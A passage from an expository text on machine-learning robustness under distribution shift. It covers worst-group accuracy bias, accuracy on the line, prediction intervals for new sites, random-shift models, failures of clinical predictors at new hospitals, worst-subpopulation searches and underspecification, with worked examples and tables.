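The lowest of many noisy accuracy estimates tends to be too low, just as the largest errors in the sine-wave test tended to be too high. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of exactly 80 percent in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 cases per group. The standard error of each group's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}}\approx 5.7\text{ percentage points}.$$

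The lowest of 20 independent normal estimates lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The lowest-scoring group will therefore show an accuracy near 69 percent, even though all the groups have the same true accuracy.

Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 82 percent in 19 groups and 72 percent in the last. Its measured worst-group accuracy will also be near 69 percent on average, even though its true minimum is 72 percent and the first model's is 80. The error shrinks slowly as the test set grows. For the first model, it takes about 1,400 cases per group to bring the expected error of the worst-group score down to 2 points.

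A low percentile has the same bias, though usually a smaller one. When predicting star ratings in WILDS, ERM has an average accuracy of 71.9 percent and an accuracy of 53.8 percent for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 72 percent and 50 test reviews, the tenth percentile would be about 64 percent. Under that assumption, noise would account for roughly 8 points of the 18-point gap, and real differences between reviewers would account for the rest.

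One remedy is to split the test data, find the worst group in one half and measure its accuracy in the other. This avoids selection bias, but the measured accuracy will overstate the true minimum if the group chosen is not the worst.

### Accuracy on the line

If models that do better on the source also do better on every target, the choice between average-case and worst-case goals makes no difference. The model with the highest source accuracy then has the lowest risk in each environment, so it has the best mean, quantiles and worst case.

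In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models by their accuracy on source and target data and found that the points lay near a line. This held for new versions of two standard image collections and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS, across different architectures, settings, amounts of training data and training times. The correlation was weaker for the tumor images in WILDS and for some artificial distortions of photographs.

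Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 in TableShift, but they pool all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both source and target, and this alone would produce a positive correlation, even if source accuracy did not predict target accuracy within any task. Liu and colleagues looked at individual pairs instead. The last column below shows the fraction of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains.

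| Prediction and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to conditional shift | Fit of the line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
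| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well where covariate shift dominates and poorly where conditional shift does, but the accident data show that the share of conditional shift does not fully explain the fit. In the tabular settings where most of the loss comes from conditional shift, a developer cannot assume that the model that performs best on the source will also perform best on the target.

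*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that the correlation between performance on the source (ID) and on the target (OOD) can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one possible cause. If some training labels are wrong, a flexible model can fit them by relying on inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. This may do little harm on the source but produces errors when those inputs shift. They show that wrong labels and irrelevant inputs together can be enough to make the correlation negative.

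Shortcuts also affect a popular way to predict target accuracy without target labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two networks agree with each other follows nearly the same line, so a developer can estimate target accuracy from agreement. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), this works well when there are no misleading correlations. When there are, both relations become curved and agreement lies above accuracy, so the estimate would be too optimistic.

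### Benchmarks without harmful shortcuts

ERM's good results might mean that shortcuts rarely fail in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that many popular benchmarks do not contain the shifts they are supposed to test, because the shortcuts in the source still work, or at least do no harm, in the target. Models that rely on shortcuts then lose no accuracy, which leads to accuracy on the line. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, non-causal correlations must reverse in the target or become much less informative for a benchmark to test reliance on causes.

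How serious this objection is depends on whether the goal is good average or worst-case performance. A benchmark for average performance should contain harmful reversals about as often as they will occur in deployment, and adding more would make the score misleading. If the goal is worst-case performance, a benchmark without reversals leaves out the targets that matter most. But researchers did not sample these benchmarks at random from the shifts that occur, so ERM's success on them is limited evidence that reversals are rare.

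A benchmark may also contain a reversal that its average hides. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used target test sets for such cases. To illustrate, an average could hide a reversal if a shortcut from the source misled the model on 40 percent of the target images.

| Model | Source accuracy | Target, other 60% of images | Target, misleading 40% | Target, all images |
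|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| 2 | 90 | 95 | 40 | 73 |

The model with higher source accuracy is also more accurate over the whole target, so plotting the two models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives a rising line. On the misleading images, the ranking reverses. In real benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets, sometimes more than half of the target test set, in which higher source accuracy was correlated with lower target accuracy. A search through enough subsets will find some negative correlations by chance, but their finding is more convincing because the images in each subset have something recognizable in common, which a chance selection would usually lack.

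Large pretrained models are harder to evaluate because their training data may already cover the shift being tested. In 2021, CLIP, a model of images and text, did better on several variants of the ImageNet photographs than ordinary models with the same accuracy on ImageNet itself, so it lay above the line fitted to those models' accuracies. Its training data from the web were far more varied than ImageNet, so images that were a shift for the other models may have been familiar to CLIP. In Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. For example, cows may still appear mostly on grass in a larger collection of photographs. Testers of a pretrained model also have to find out whether its training data included the target environment. Otherwise they cannot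 tell whether the model generalized to a new environment or had already seen it.

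## Studies repeated at many real sites

When many laboratories run the same experiment, a researcher can hide one site's outcomes, predict its result from another site, and check the prediction. The prediction is usually an interval meant to contain the new site's result 95 percent of the time. The share of sites where it does, called *coverage*, is an average over sites, so it bears on the average-case goal. The results that fall outside the intervals, and how far outside they fall, bear on the worst-case goal. The width of the intervals matters as much as their coverage, because a wide enough interval would contain any result.

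The number of sites still limits such a test. With 29 sites, there are 812 ordered pairs of different source and target sites, but they all reuse the same 29 draws from the meta-distribution $Q$.

### An interval for the next site

If several sites have already reported outcomes, the standard tool is *random-effects meta-analysis*. It treats the sites' true results as draws from a normal distribution, as in the length-of-stay example, and estimates their mean $\mu$ and the variance $\tau^2$ between sites. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, give a prediction interval for the true result at a new site. With $K$ sites it is

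$$\hat\mu\;\pm\;t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $t_{K-2}$ is the 97.5 percent quantile of Student's $t$ distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom, and SE is the standard error of the estimated mean.

In the length-of-stay example, the hospitals' averages had a mean of 10 days and a variance of 4. With five hospitals of 100 patients each, the estimate of the mean had an error variance of 1. If the analyst's estimates are exactly right, the interval for a sixth hospital is $10\pm 3.18\sqrt{5}$, or about 3 to 17 days. With fifty hospitals of ten patients each, the interval is $10\pm 4.2$ days. Even with unlimited data, it would be $10\pm 3.9$ days, because the hospitals themselves differ.

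Readers often look at the confidence interval for the mean instead, which is much narrower. With fifty hospitals it is about $10\pm 1$ days, and only about 40 percent of hospitals have a true average in that range. A forecast of what the next hospital will *report* needs a wider interval than either, because that hospital's sample is noisy too. For a report based on 25 patients, the interval from fifty hospitals becomes $10\pm 5.8$ days.

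The random-effects interval is an average-case tool because it should contain the results of 95 percent of sites drawn from the same $Q$ but does not limit how far outside it the other 5 percent can fall. It also requires outcomes from several sites, which analysts often lack.

### Predicting one laboratory's result from another's

Jin and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the analyst has complete data from one site but only the participants' background characteristics from the target site. Their data come from two replication projects, the Pipeline Project and Many Labs 1, in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Together these contain 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The target sites' outcomes were also recorded, so Jin and colleagues could compare four kinds of interval with the results at each site.

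| What the interval allows to differ between sites | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing except sampling error | Coverage too low |
| The mix of participants (covariate shift) | Coverage still too low |
| Also the relation of outcome to background, in the worst way within a set limit | Valid coverage only when the limit was calibrated on the data, and then very wide |
| The same relation, by no more than the observed covariate shift suggests | Reliable coverage with much narrower intervals |

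The second row is consistent with the tabular benchmarks, where conditional shift was the most common kind. Reweighting the source participants to resemble the target participants didn't remove most of the problem.

The third row is the worst-case approach, where it is again hard to choose how large to make the ambiguity set. Calibrating its size requires outcomes from other sites that differ in similar ways. Even then, the interval must allow for the shift in the set that moves the result the most, although most real shifts of that size move it much less.

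Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, assume that the probability density of any outcome, given a person's background and treatment, differs between trial and target by at most a factor $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda=2$, an outcome may be between half and twice as common in the target as in the trial. The worst case gives the highest outcomes the largest allowed weight and the lowest the smallest, much like the adversary behind the conditional value at risk. In a simulation where they know the truth, they show how much depends on the choice of $\Lambda$.

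In simulated trials with 500 participants and a target sample of 1,000, an ordinary bootstrap interval, which allows only for sampling error, had a width of 0.80 and covered the true effect about 70 percent of the time.

| Limit $\Lambda$ | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 97.6% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 1.63 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.76 |

Choosing a limit of 2.0 to be safe would make the interval twice as wide as necessary. If the limit were well below 1.4, coverage would be too low, and the analyst could not detect this from the trial data. Asiaee and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest $\Lambda$ at which the interval includes zero, so that readers can judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

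The method in the fourth row of the first table sets its limit from the observed covariate shift, so the analyst does not choose it freely. If participants' backgrounds at two sites differ by about 0.05 standard deviations, for example, the analyst assumes that the part of the outcome not explained by background has also shifted by about 0.05 of its own standard deviations. Jin and colleagues found that the observed covariate shift often bounds the conditional shift, but only when both are standardized in this way. The definitions of the two shifts do not imply this pattern, so it needs an explanation.

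### Many small random shifts

Jeong and Rothenhäusler propose one, based on the small, unintended deviations between teams that share a protocol. They model the combined effect of these deviations as follows:

1. Divide all possible cases, meaning combinations of inputs and outcome, into $m$ cells that are equally likely in the target.
2. For each cell, draw an independent positive random weight $W$ with a mean of 1.
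3. Multiply each cell's probability by its weight, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the source distribution.

Each cell fixes both the inputs and the outcome, so the weights produce covariate shift and conditional shift together. The shift is random and has no preferred direction.

A central limit theorem follows, because an average over many cells with independent weights is approximately normal. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, give a version that includes sampling error. Take any quantity $f$ that one can compute from a case, such as a patient's age or length of stay. The difference between its averages in a source sample of $n_s$ cases and a target sample of $n_t$ cases is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of

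$$\Big(\frac{1}{n_s}+\frac{1}{n_t}+\delta^2\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}(f),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m}.$$

The strength of the shift, $\delta^2$, is the same for every $f$. An analyst can therefore estimate it from how much the covariates' averages differ and then apply it to the outcome, which nobody has measured in the target. Jin and colleagues found this pattern.

For example, suppose there are 100 cells and each weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The variance of the weights is 0.25, so $\delta^2$ is 0.0025 and $\delta$ is 0.05. If patients' stays have a standard deviation of 10 days, the shift typically moves the average stay by half a day. With 200 patients at each of two hospitals, sampling error is larger than that, and a 95 percent interval that ignores the shift still has 92 percent coverage. With 10,000 patients at each, coverage falls to 41 percent because the interval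 is much narrower but the real difference between the hospitals is as large as before.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the averages of smaller subgroups shift more, in inverse proportion to the square root of the subgroup's share of the population. If the average stay in the whole population typically shifts by 0.5 days, the average for a subgroup of 4 percent whose stays vary as much as everyone else's typically shifts by 2.5 days. The risk in the worst group may therefore change considerably between sites even when the overall mean hardly moves.

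The same example shows why worst-case intervals are so wide. Suppose an adversary assigns the same weights, giving 1.5 to every cell with an above-average stay and 0.5 to the rest. If stays are normally distributed, the average rises by 4 days. Dividing the cases into 10,000 cells instead of 100 reduces the typical movement under random weights from half a day to a twentieth of a day, because their effects mostly cancel. The adversary can still move the average by 4 days, because matching the weights to length of stay prevents their effects from canceling.

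Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give a formula for the worst case. If the data are normal with a variance of 1 and the target may lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $\rho$ of the source, the interval for the target's mean is

$$\text{sample mean}\;\pm\;\Big(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\rho}\Big).$$

The second term does not shrink as $n$ grows. In the example, the weights have a divergence of about 0.13, which adds 0.51 standard deviations, or 5.1 days, on each side. Under the random-shift model with 100 cells, the allowance for the shift itself is only about 1 day, but it doesn't shrink with more patients either. In both cases, a larger sample from the same hospital cannot remove the uncertainty about the next hospital.

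### Weights for several sources

With several sources, the random-shift model also determines how much to rely on each. Jeong and Rothenhäusler minimize a weighted sum of the sources' training losses, with one weight $\beta_k$ for each whole dataset. When the samples are large, the expected excess risk in the target is proportional to

$$\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each source's shift and the covariances between them. If two sources shift independently with strengths of 0.0025 and 0.01, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined strength is 0.002, lower than that of either source alone. If two sources tend to deviate from the target in the same direction, the second adds less. Ordinary random-effects meta-analysis treats the sites as independent and so misses this.

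The analyst doesn't know $\Sigma$, but can look for the weights that make the sources' combined covariate averages match the target's. This is an ordinary regression in which each dataset is a variable and each covariate average is an observation. The precision of the weights depends on the number of covariate averages, not the number of patients.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the random-shift model on gene expression in 44 human tissues from 450 donors, treating each tissue as a site. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they measured how each pair's activity varied together in each tissue. When one tissue's 1,000 values were plotted against another's, the points lay near a line for some pairs of tissues, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 in one case, but another comparison had an $R^2$ of 0.02. The model predicts such lines when the two tissues' weights are correlated. Differences from the target tissue,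 the brain's cortex, were also close to normally distributed, as the central limit theorem implies.

They then approximated the cortex with four other tissues. The frontal cortex received a weight of 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two kinds of fat tissue 0.05 and 0.00. These weights roughly halved the squared mismatch compared with equal weights. A biologist would expect this ranking, although the method had no information about anatomy. However, this tests how well the model describes the shift, not predictions for an unseen outcome.

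Jeong and Rothenhäusler ran such a test on the income data. They trained a model of people's incomes on data from California, gradually added data from Puerto Rico, and measured the error in other states. They compared three ways to weight the training data: weighting all people equally, weighting each person by how typical their characteristics are of the target state, and giving each of the two datasets a single weight. They chose the dataset weights by matching the shares of about 500 occupations.

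In Texas, a little data from Puerto Rico reduced the error under all three schemes. With more of these data, the error rose again under the first two schemes but stayed low under the third, which used dataset weights. In Washington state, the data from Puerto Rico increased the error from the start under the first two schemes, while the third gave these data a weight near zero. Adding data can make a model worse, and weighting individuals by their characteristics did not prevent this because much of the difference between California and Puerto Rico is conditional shift.

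Sometimes the target supplies only summaries. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, consider a retail chain with detailed sales records from one store and only averages from the others. They first check the model by plotting the standardized differences between stores. These look approximately normal but are more spread out than sampling error would make them, which fits random shift. Their method then moves the model trained on the first store part of the way toward the target's summaries. For a simple average, the best fraction of the way is

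$$\frac{1/n_s+\delta^2}{1/n_s+1/n_t+\delta^2}.$$

With $\delta^2=0.0025$ and 10,000 cases from each store, the step is 96 percent of the way, whereas an analyst who ignored the shift would move only 50 percent. In the experiments, a smaller step of this kind improved on the original model. Allowing for the shift improved predictions further, nearly as much as choosing the step on the test data. The formula resembles shrinkage toward a population mean, with the source store in place of that mean.

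### Sites that differ on purpose

Jin and colleagues limit their finding to sites that try to do the same thing. They do not expect it to hold when recruitment changes or the data serve a different purpose, because the shift then has a direction. The covariates may also be a poor gauge then. For example, a hospital that starts admitting only severe cases could have patients of the same age and sex as before but very different outcomes.

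Jin and Rothenhäusler tested how much this matters on three datasets. One of their methods treats the whole shift as random. Another, a hybrid, looks for systematic differences in covariates, corrects for them by reweighting, and treats the rest as random. They compared both with two standard methods that assume only covariate shift.

In the Pipeline data, the project's leader had invited laboratories where the original finding was expected to replicate, so there was little reason to expect systematic differences. The standard methods had large errors and low coverage. The random-shift method's error was up to 40 percent lower for one hypothesis, and its intervals had reliable coverage. The second dataset has 13 groups of participants whom the investigators had chosen to differ. As expected, the hybrid method usually had the lowest error there, but the random-shift method came close, and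 both had coverage of at least 95 percent. In simulations, the random-shift method kept its coverage under systematic shift because it treated the systematic part as a stronger random shift and so produced wider intervals than necessary.

The task on the third dataset, the hardest, was to predict the share of people in one US state who earn more than $50,000, using another state's data. Both new methods had lower errors than the standard ones, but their intervals still missed too often for several target states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that incomes may shift more between states than the covariates do, in which case a single $\delta^2$ is too small for the outcome. The states were not chosen to be alike, so the failure is consistent with the limit Jin and colleagues set.

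A worst-case method can use the direction of a shift if the analyst knows it. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2025) applies Wasserstein DRO before a study begins to choose sites that protect against a specified shift. One test reuses data from Tennessee's STAR experiment on class sizes, under the assumption that it included too few schools with poor students. The chosen sites gave lower bias and mean squared error under that shift. Because the shift is partly simulated, the test shows the benefit of guarding against the right shift but not how often researchers can identify it in advance.

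### Predictors that failed at new hospitals

Clinical prediction often falls outside the random-shift model, because hospitals differ in whom they treat, how they record diagnoses and when they order tests. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, covers 38,455 stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

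The developer had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the developer's recommended range, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Part of the gap in AUROC may come from differences in how the two evaluations defined sepsis and scored repeated predictions, but a hospital that relied on the published figure would be misled either way.

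Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ranks patients only by the source of their X-ray has an AUROC of 0.861. Networks could identify the source of an image almost perfectly, so the pneumonia model could have used it as a shortcut, which would not help on images from Indiana. Such a large difference in the rate of disease is unlikely to be the sum of many small chance effects. Measuring the AUROC within each source would have removed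 the shortcut's advantage before any external test, because all the images being compared would have the same source.

A random-effects interval for the AUROC at the next hospital could have warned users of the sepsis model, but only because it would have been very wide. Suppose a developer had tested a model at three hospitals and found AUROCs of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.83. Three sites leave one degree of freedom, for which $t_{K-2}$ is 12.7. Even with no sampling error, the interval would run from 0.28 to above 1, the highest possible value. Three similar results therefore could not have ruled out an AUROC of 0.63 at a fourth hospital, even if that hospital had been drawn at random from the same population.

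## Looking for the worst case of a trained model

A hospital about to install a model usually has one finished model and one collection of test data, not results from dozens of other sites. Testing the model on random cases estimates its mean risk. A search that finds a failure gives a lower bound on the worst case, since the search may have missed worse ones. A certificate, which is a proof or calculation that covers every admissible target, gives an upper bound if its assumptions hold.

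In the five-hospital example, testing predictor A on random patients from all five hospitals would give an error rate near 12 percent. A search that found the fifth hospital would show that the maximum error rate is at least 40 percent. Ruling out a higher maximum would require an argument that covers every hospital.

### What a clean random test rules out

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent random tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about 0.03 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. After $n$ tests without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$. One failure in 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.047 percent.

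This bounds the average failure rate on the distribution that supplied the tests. To extend it to other distributions, the tester needs a limit on how far the mix of inputs can change, like the cap behind the conditional value at risk. Suppose every kind of input is at most 50 times as common in use as in testing, so that a kind of question that made up 0.01 percent of the tests makes up at most 0.5 percent of use. The failure rate in use is then at most 50 times the rate in testing, and the bound becomes 1.5 percent. A deliberate attack can exceed almost any cap. For inputs that the tests could never contain, the factor is infinite, so there is no bound.

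Strict requirements quickly become impossible to test directly. Showing that a model fails at most once in a million cases takes 3 million tests without a failure, or 150 million if weights can rise 50-fold. The aviation target that Navaie cites, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers can instead combine the failure rates of separate parts, but the result depends on whether the parts fail independently.

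### The worst subpopulation in the test data

Test data contain more information about shifts than their average reveals. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for the part of the data where a model does worst under a shift that the user describes. The user sorts the variables into three groups:

- Immutable variables keep their distribution. These might be patients' ages and illnesses.
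- Mutable variables may change their distribution given the immutable ones. An example is whether a doctor orders a blood test.
- All other variables, such as the result of the blood test, keep their relation to the first two groups.

The user also chooses a fraction $\alpha$, and the method finds the subpopulation with the highest mean loss among those that contain this fraction of the cases. It may select cases only by their mutable and immutable variables, and the immutable variables must have the same distribution in the subpopulation as in the full data. The choice of $\alpha$ caps the reweighting at $1/\alpha$.

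Suppose doctors order a blood test for 20 percent of patients, whatever their age and illness. A model is wrong about 15 percent of the patients who had the test and 5 percent of the others, or 7 percent overall. With $\alpha=1/2$, the share of patients with a test can double to 40 percent, which gives a worst-case error of 9 percent. With $\alpha=0.2$, everyone in the worst subpopulation has had the test, and the error is 15 percent. An adversary who could reweight patients one by one could double the weight of every error and reach 14 percent at $\alpha=1/2$, but no change in how doctors order tests would have that effect.

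Real data have too many combinations of variables for such a table, so Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the worst case as follows:

1. Split the data into several parts.
2. For the cases in each part, use the other parts to fit $\hat\mu$, a prediction of the loss from the mutable and immutable variables.
3. Also fit $\hat\eta$, the level that the highest fraction $\alpha$ of predicted losses exceeds among cases with the same immutable variables.
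4. Average the following quantity over all cases, where $\ell$ is the actual loss and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ +\frac{1}{\alpha}\,[\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta]\,(\ell-\hat\mu).$$

The first two terms are the formula for the conditional value at risk, with predicted losses in place of actual ones. The last term uses the actual losses of the selected cases to correct the predictions. Under the paper's conditions, this correction lets the estimate's error shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ cases, even if the fitted predictions improve more slowly.

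Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. At the hospital that supplied the data, doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11 percent of patients. The researchers held demographics and disease fixed and let the ordering of tests change. In the worst 39 percent of patients, the ordering rate was 23 percent. A second hospital with similar patients had the same rate, and the model's accuracy there roughly equalled the estimate for the worst 39 percent.

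This tests the estimate at a real hospital, but only one. The theory also didn't require such close agreement, because a worst case is only an estimate of how low accuracy could fall, and most hospitals with more testing should do better. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1 percent of the patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9 percent of the time.

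The search also found that having sepsis and being tested were less closely related in smaller subpopulations where the model did worse. The model should therefore do worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test only patients they suspect of being ill. Doubling the rate of test orders alone, however, did little harm to its performance.

Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that the method only reweights cases, so data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in intensive care, where some events have no counterpart in the emergency department. The worst case is also hard to estimate when the fraction $\alpha$ is small. The standard error grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and the fitted prediction may smooth over a rare group with high losses, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

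### Shifts described by a few parameters

A user may not know what fraction of the population to choose. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which doctors test about 73 percent of sick patients and 27 percent of healthy ones. For any fraction below 27 percent, the worst subpopulation consists of healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not, a pattern of testing that no hospital follows.

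They instead describe a shift by how much it changes the log-odds of an event. If $\eta$ is the log-odds that a patient gets a test, the shifted value is $\eta+\delta$, and the user limits the size of $\delta$. In the blood-test example, $\delta=1$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises the share of patients with a test from 20 to 40 percent. With several variables, or different changes for sick and healthy patients, $\delta$ is a vector, and the user limits its norm.

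Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is hard in general. Thams and colleagues approximate the mean loss by a quadratic function,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\ell]+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

whose maximum over a limited region a computer can find quickly. Both $g$ and $H$ are covariances that an analyst can estimate from the original data. In the blood-test example, $g$ is $0.2\times0.8\times10=1.6$ points and $H$ is 0.96. For $\delta=1$ the formula gives an error of 9.08 percent, and the exact figure is 9.05. For $\delta=3$ it gives 16.1 percent, which is impossible because even patients with a test have an error of only 15 percent. The approximation is good only for small shifts.

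Their main test used a classifier that guesses gender from pictures of faces. An image generator made the pictures, so Thams and colleagues could control attributes such as baldness or lipstick and create new pictures under any shift. They let 31 probabilities change and limited $\delta$ to a length of at most 2. Accuracy fell from 91.2 percent to 87.4 percent under the worst shifts they found. One typical shift made baldness more common among older women (from 5 to 11 percent) and less common among young men (from 38 to 21 percent). It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

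Geometry explains most of this. In 31 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has only $1/\sqrt{31}$, or about 18 percent, of the largest first-order effect. So a shift made up of many unrelated changes is usually much milder than the worst shift of the same size, as in the random-shift model for repeated studies. A tester who tries only random shifts will therefore learn very little about the maximum effect, though they will learn about the average.

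Thams and colleagues measured the accuracy on new pictures, so the worst-case drop is at least the 3.8 points they found. Maximizing an estimate of the loss is less reliable. When they searched with a reweighted estimate instead, the estimated accuracy under the selected shifts was 82.1 percent, but the actual accuracy was 88.9 percent. The search had selected shifts for which the estimate happened to be too pessimistic, the same bias that affects worst-group scores.

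The method also requires the user to record the attributes that may change and to choose a sensible set of possible changes. Thams and colleagues warn that if the set leaves out an important real change, a good worst-case result can give false confidence.

### Equal averages, different failures

Two models with the same average score can have very different worst cases, even if the same code produced them from the same data. In a simple epidemic model, for example, the number of infections initially grows at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is how many days people stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, so early data fit both equally well. But if nothing else changes, about 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second.

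D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out source data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and other arbitrary details. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model 30 times. They tested all these models on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

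| Test images | 50 ordinary networks | 30 versions of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the accuracies are roughly normal, the best and worst of 50 networks should differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, which is half a point on the standard test set and about 11 points on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on the standard test set and its accuracy on the distorted photographs. Accuracy on the line helps little here, because that pattern appears across models with very different source accuracies, and these networks all have nearly the same source accuracy.

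Models for detecting eye disease showed similar differences. Ten models that differed only in their starting values for fine-tuning varied more in AUROC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the larger variation.

D'Amour and colleagues also analyze a simplified neural network mathematically. For any one trained network, they can construct a small shift that roughly triples its error but barely affects another network with different random features. The worst-case shift therefore differs between trained models, so a developer who searches for failures and then retrains, even with the same code and data, has to search again.

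Underspecification reduces the conflict between average-case and worst-case performance. If 50 networks have the same mean risk, we can pick the one with the best worst-case result without increasing mean risk. But it is hard to know which stress tests to base the choice on, since a network that performs well on pixelated images may still perform poorly on blurred ones.

### The worst fault and the mean over faults

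In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test models that forecast quantities such as freeway traffic or wind turbine power from sensor readings. They add one of eight simulated faults to the readings, such as noise, a brief spike or a sensor that keeps repeating its last value, and leave the quantity to forecast unchanged. For each fault they average the squared error over a range of severities, so their worst case is the type of fault with the highest average error, not the worst single disturbance.

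They also divide each model's error under a fault by its error without faults. On three of the four datasets, the model with the smallest ratio for its worst fault also had the smallest mean ratio. The exception was the freeway dataset, shown here for five of the seven models.

| Model | Error without faults | Mean error over faults | Error under worst fault | Mean ratio | Ratio for worst fault |
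|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.587 | 0.759 | 1.296 | 1.676 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.728 | 1.111 | 1.265 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.740 | 0.806 | 1.081 | 1.177 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.932 | 1.071 | 1.284 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 0.778 | 1.150 | 1.293 | 1.911 |

Each of the four criteria that involve faults selects a different model. PatchTST has the lowest mean error over faults, but ModernTCN has the lowest error under the worst fault, so the best model depends on whether the goal is average-case or worst-case performance. GRU and DLinear do best on the ratios, but they look stable partly because they forecast poorly even without faults. Although DLinear has the best worst-fault ratio, PatchTST has a lower error when each model is tested on its own worst fault. GRU and Chronos-2 have the same mean error over faults, but Chronos-2 has a much higher error under its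 worst fault.

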